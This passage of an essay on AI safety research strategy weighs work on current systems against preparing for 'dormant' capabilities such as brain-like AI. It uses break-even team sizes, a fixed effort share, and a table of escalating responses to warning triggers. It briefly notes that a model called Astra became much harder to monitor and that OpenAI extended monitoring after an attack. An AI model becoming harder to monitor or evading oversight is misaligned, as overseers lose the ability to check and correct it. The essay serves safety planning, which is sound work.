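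**Brain-like learning.** Nobody has demonstrated an AI that learns as the human brain does, so this isn't strictly a dormant capability, and there is no starting date for applying Lindy's law. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories of how the cortex works. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the simulations based on those theories as "unimpressive toy models", and nothing better appears to have become public by December 2026.

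Byrnes estimated in 2025 that brain-like AI would probably arrive between 2030 and 2050. A three-year project could therefore wait a little, but the work he has in mind would take longer. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately produce all human motives, including kindness. If researchers understood those circuits, programmers might be able to write something similar into an AI's reward function. If this work takes ten years and every date in his range is equally likely, the chance that brain-like AI arrives first is about a third.

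That assumes he is right that a brain-like method will replace language models. Someone who gives his view a 10% chance gets a p of about 3% and a break-even team of seven. Since McAleese found only Byrnes working on the problem, even this sceptic should want a few more people to work on it.

Byrnes would use very different inputs. At 90% confidence in his view, the break-even team is about 60 people. He also calls the dangers of AI before the new method arrives "a lesser problem", and if brain-like AI is ten times as dangerous, the break-even team grows to 600. The dispute over how many people should work on this is therefore mainly about whether he is right and how bad the result would be, and much less about how few people work on it now.

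Adoption of a safeguard would also be slow. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. Persuading all of them to use the safeguard would be much harder than persuading a handful of large companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both reported to be keeping strong models off the market in late 2026. Such models are dormant only commercially, because employees already use them, so p is 1. Most methods for monitoring one model should work on its successor, but Astra showed that a new model can suddenly become much harder to monitor, so a carry-over of 90% may be optimistic.

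For practical purposes, these models belong in the same category as commercial products. People are already using them, so they are no longer dormant, and any new research project will finish after that use has begun. The most useful short-term work is applying existing methods, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face.

Researchers outside the companies can do little of this work without access to the models. Sarma and colleagues conclude that evaluators need trusted access to leading systems before release and the skills to assess them. A funder might therefore do better to pay for lawyers and negotiators who can secure access for a few researchers than for a hundred more researchers who can't run the models.

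### Three policies

If all effort goes to current systems, no one spends years on a capability that never comes into use, and experiments quickly show researchers where they are wrong. This is the best choice if nearly everything they learn carries over to new capabilities. If it doesn't, they start work on each new problem only when a product appears. The tests that revealed how hard Astra was to monitor existed only because researchers had developed them in the previous year or so.

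Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early. Preparing too little could let a dangerous capability into use without safeguards, while preparing too soon mostly means having experts and testing facilities before they are needed. But money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones, and people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. A cap on the budget for dormant capabilities is one way to limit this spending.

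*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some indirect support for setting a fixed share in advance. It considers a company that divides its computing power among safety research, improving its models and serving customers. In this scenario, committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also makes models more capable, as RLHF did.

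Gan also finds that early safety research is especially valuable, because its findings protect people from then on. The scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. Shifting some computing power from customers to safety, especially in the early months, lowers the chance to 51%. But Gan treats safety knowledge as a single stock and doesn't separate work on current systems from work on dormant ones. His *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also considers knowledge that loses value as AI changes. This loss of value favours later research, but waiting leaves people less protected in the meantime.

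In *Timing Technology*, Branwen draws a similar policy from the history of start-ups. He thinks people generally stick too closely to what already works, and recommends shifting effort gradually towards what succeeds while still taking occasional long shots. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a statistical method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. A capability with a 5% chance of mattering most would get about 5% of the effort. If returns are logarithmic, the best division is much the same, since each team's size should be proportional to p × s × c.

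A 5% share would be about 50 people, enough to cover five dormant capabilities if each needs a team of ten. Someone would have to choose which capabilities to cover.

**Monitoring with triggers.** A few people could instead monitor many candidate capabilities and call in others when one starts to look serious. The choice of trigger matters a lot. Sarma and colleagues tie safety and security measures to what a system has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is "concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available". They add that real-world obstacles affect how dangerous a demonstrated ability is.

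A trigger helps only if it comes early enough:

warning ≥ remaining research time + adoption time

Huginn preceded Astra by 19 months, which is too little warning for a project that takes 36 months. It would have been enough if a small team had already done the first 17 months of work. Monitoring therefore works best alongside a fixed share of effort, which can cover the slow early steps so that a larger group can finish the project when the trigger comes.

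False alarms are the main expense. If patent citations were the trigger, there would be about 430 alarms for every paper that took off. A two-month study of each would take some 72 person-years, but a day's reading would take only about two. The response should therefore start small and grow with the evidence. One possible arrangement, with invented team sizes, is:

| Trigger | Response | People |
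|---|---|---|
| Someone shows that a method works at all | Read the evidence and judge whether it could do harm | One, for a day |
| It works in a general AI system, or outsiders repeat the result | Build a small prototype, tests and a first monitor | Five to ten |
| A developer trains a large model with it, or credible reports say so | Run the tests before release and adapt the monitor | Dozens, moved from current systems |

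Sarma and colleagues warn against responding automatically to such signs. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and people often disagree about what a milestone means when it is reached. But the lack of policy change could equally show that milestones have no effect unless someone has promised to act on them. A research funder can commit in advance to the minor responses, since a wasted day or a small unneeded prototype does little damage, and leave the decision to move dozens of people to human judgement.

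The checks would have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI advances quickly, and an entry in their own table of current abilities became outdated within months. In early 2026 the table rated leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September AI had scored 94% on it.

Outsiders cannot observe some of the best triggers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. AI companies are in the best position to measure this share, but may not want competitors or regulators to know it. The trigger would work only if they agreed to report the figure or a law required them to.
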